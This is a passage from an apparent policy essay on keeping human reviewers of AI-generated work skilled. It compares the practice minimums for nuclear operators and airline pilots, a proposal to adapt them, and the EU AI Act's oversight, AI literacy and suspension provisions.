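Tests reduce the number further. If tests alone are enough to check 300 of the 400 weekly changes, the remaining 100 require four reviewers at the start, including the reserve. A group that small is fragile, because one resignation removes a quarter of it. The company also needs people to write and update the tests, though not all of those people need production skill.

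Organisations that share specifications can share experts, as Mathlib's users do. A small firm might also hire outside reviewers when its checker fails, but if hundreds of firms use the same checker, they will all need reviewers at the same time.

### Rules that already require practice

In some industries, regulators set a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, *Conditions of licenses*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep their licences active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures, so they also help operators who are still skilled but have lost track of the plant's condition.

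Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. If the hypothetical company's 14 reviewers each worked without AI for that long every quarter, the practice would take as much time as about one and a half full-time jobs. But nobody has shown that programmers need as much practice as reactor operators.

Routine shifts seldom include an emergency, so besides working the minimum time on shift, nuclear operators must take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) describes how the agency is revising its licensing rules, but the shift minimum was still in force in July 2026.

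The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient.

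That rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so a pilot can meet it while getting little practice at flying by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. An employer that only encourages engineers to write some code by hand may also have trouble telling how often they do it.

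Gan and Gan suggest adapting the nuclear rules to checking AI work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take periodic tests without AI, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The employer would base that minimum on how many errors reviewers have to catch, rather than on a fixed number of hours. This seems better because it lets the employer find out whether writing code, reviewing it or doing exercises keeps reviewers good at catching errors.

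The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* also says institutions should require regular practice without AI. It proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. That tests production skill, so an employer that only needs people to check AI output should test checking directly.

The European Union's AI Act contains no practice requirement of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm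 a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26 doesn't specify how often those people should practise, whether anyone should test them without the AI, or what happens if they lose their competence. An organisation could appoint a highly skilled radiologist and have no specific duty under that article to retest them five years later. A regulator might argue that the radiologist must still be competent then, but without tests it would be hard to show that they weren't.

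*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act's requirement on "AI literacy" doesn't fill the gap. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must support their staff in developing it, but are explicitly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. AI literacy is also a different skill, since a recruiter may understand how an AI system ranks applicants and still be unable to tell that it has rejected a good one.

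Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Suspension removes the AI that does the work, not just the AI that checks it. An employer that suspends a system for sorting job applications must either stop hiring or have people who can still sort the applications.
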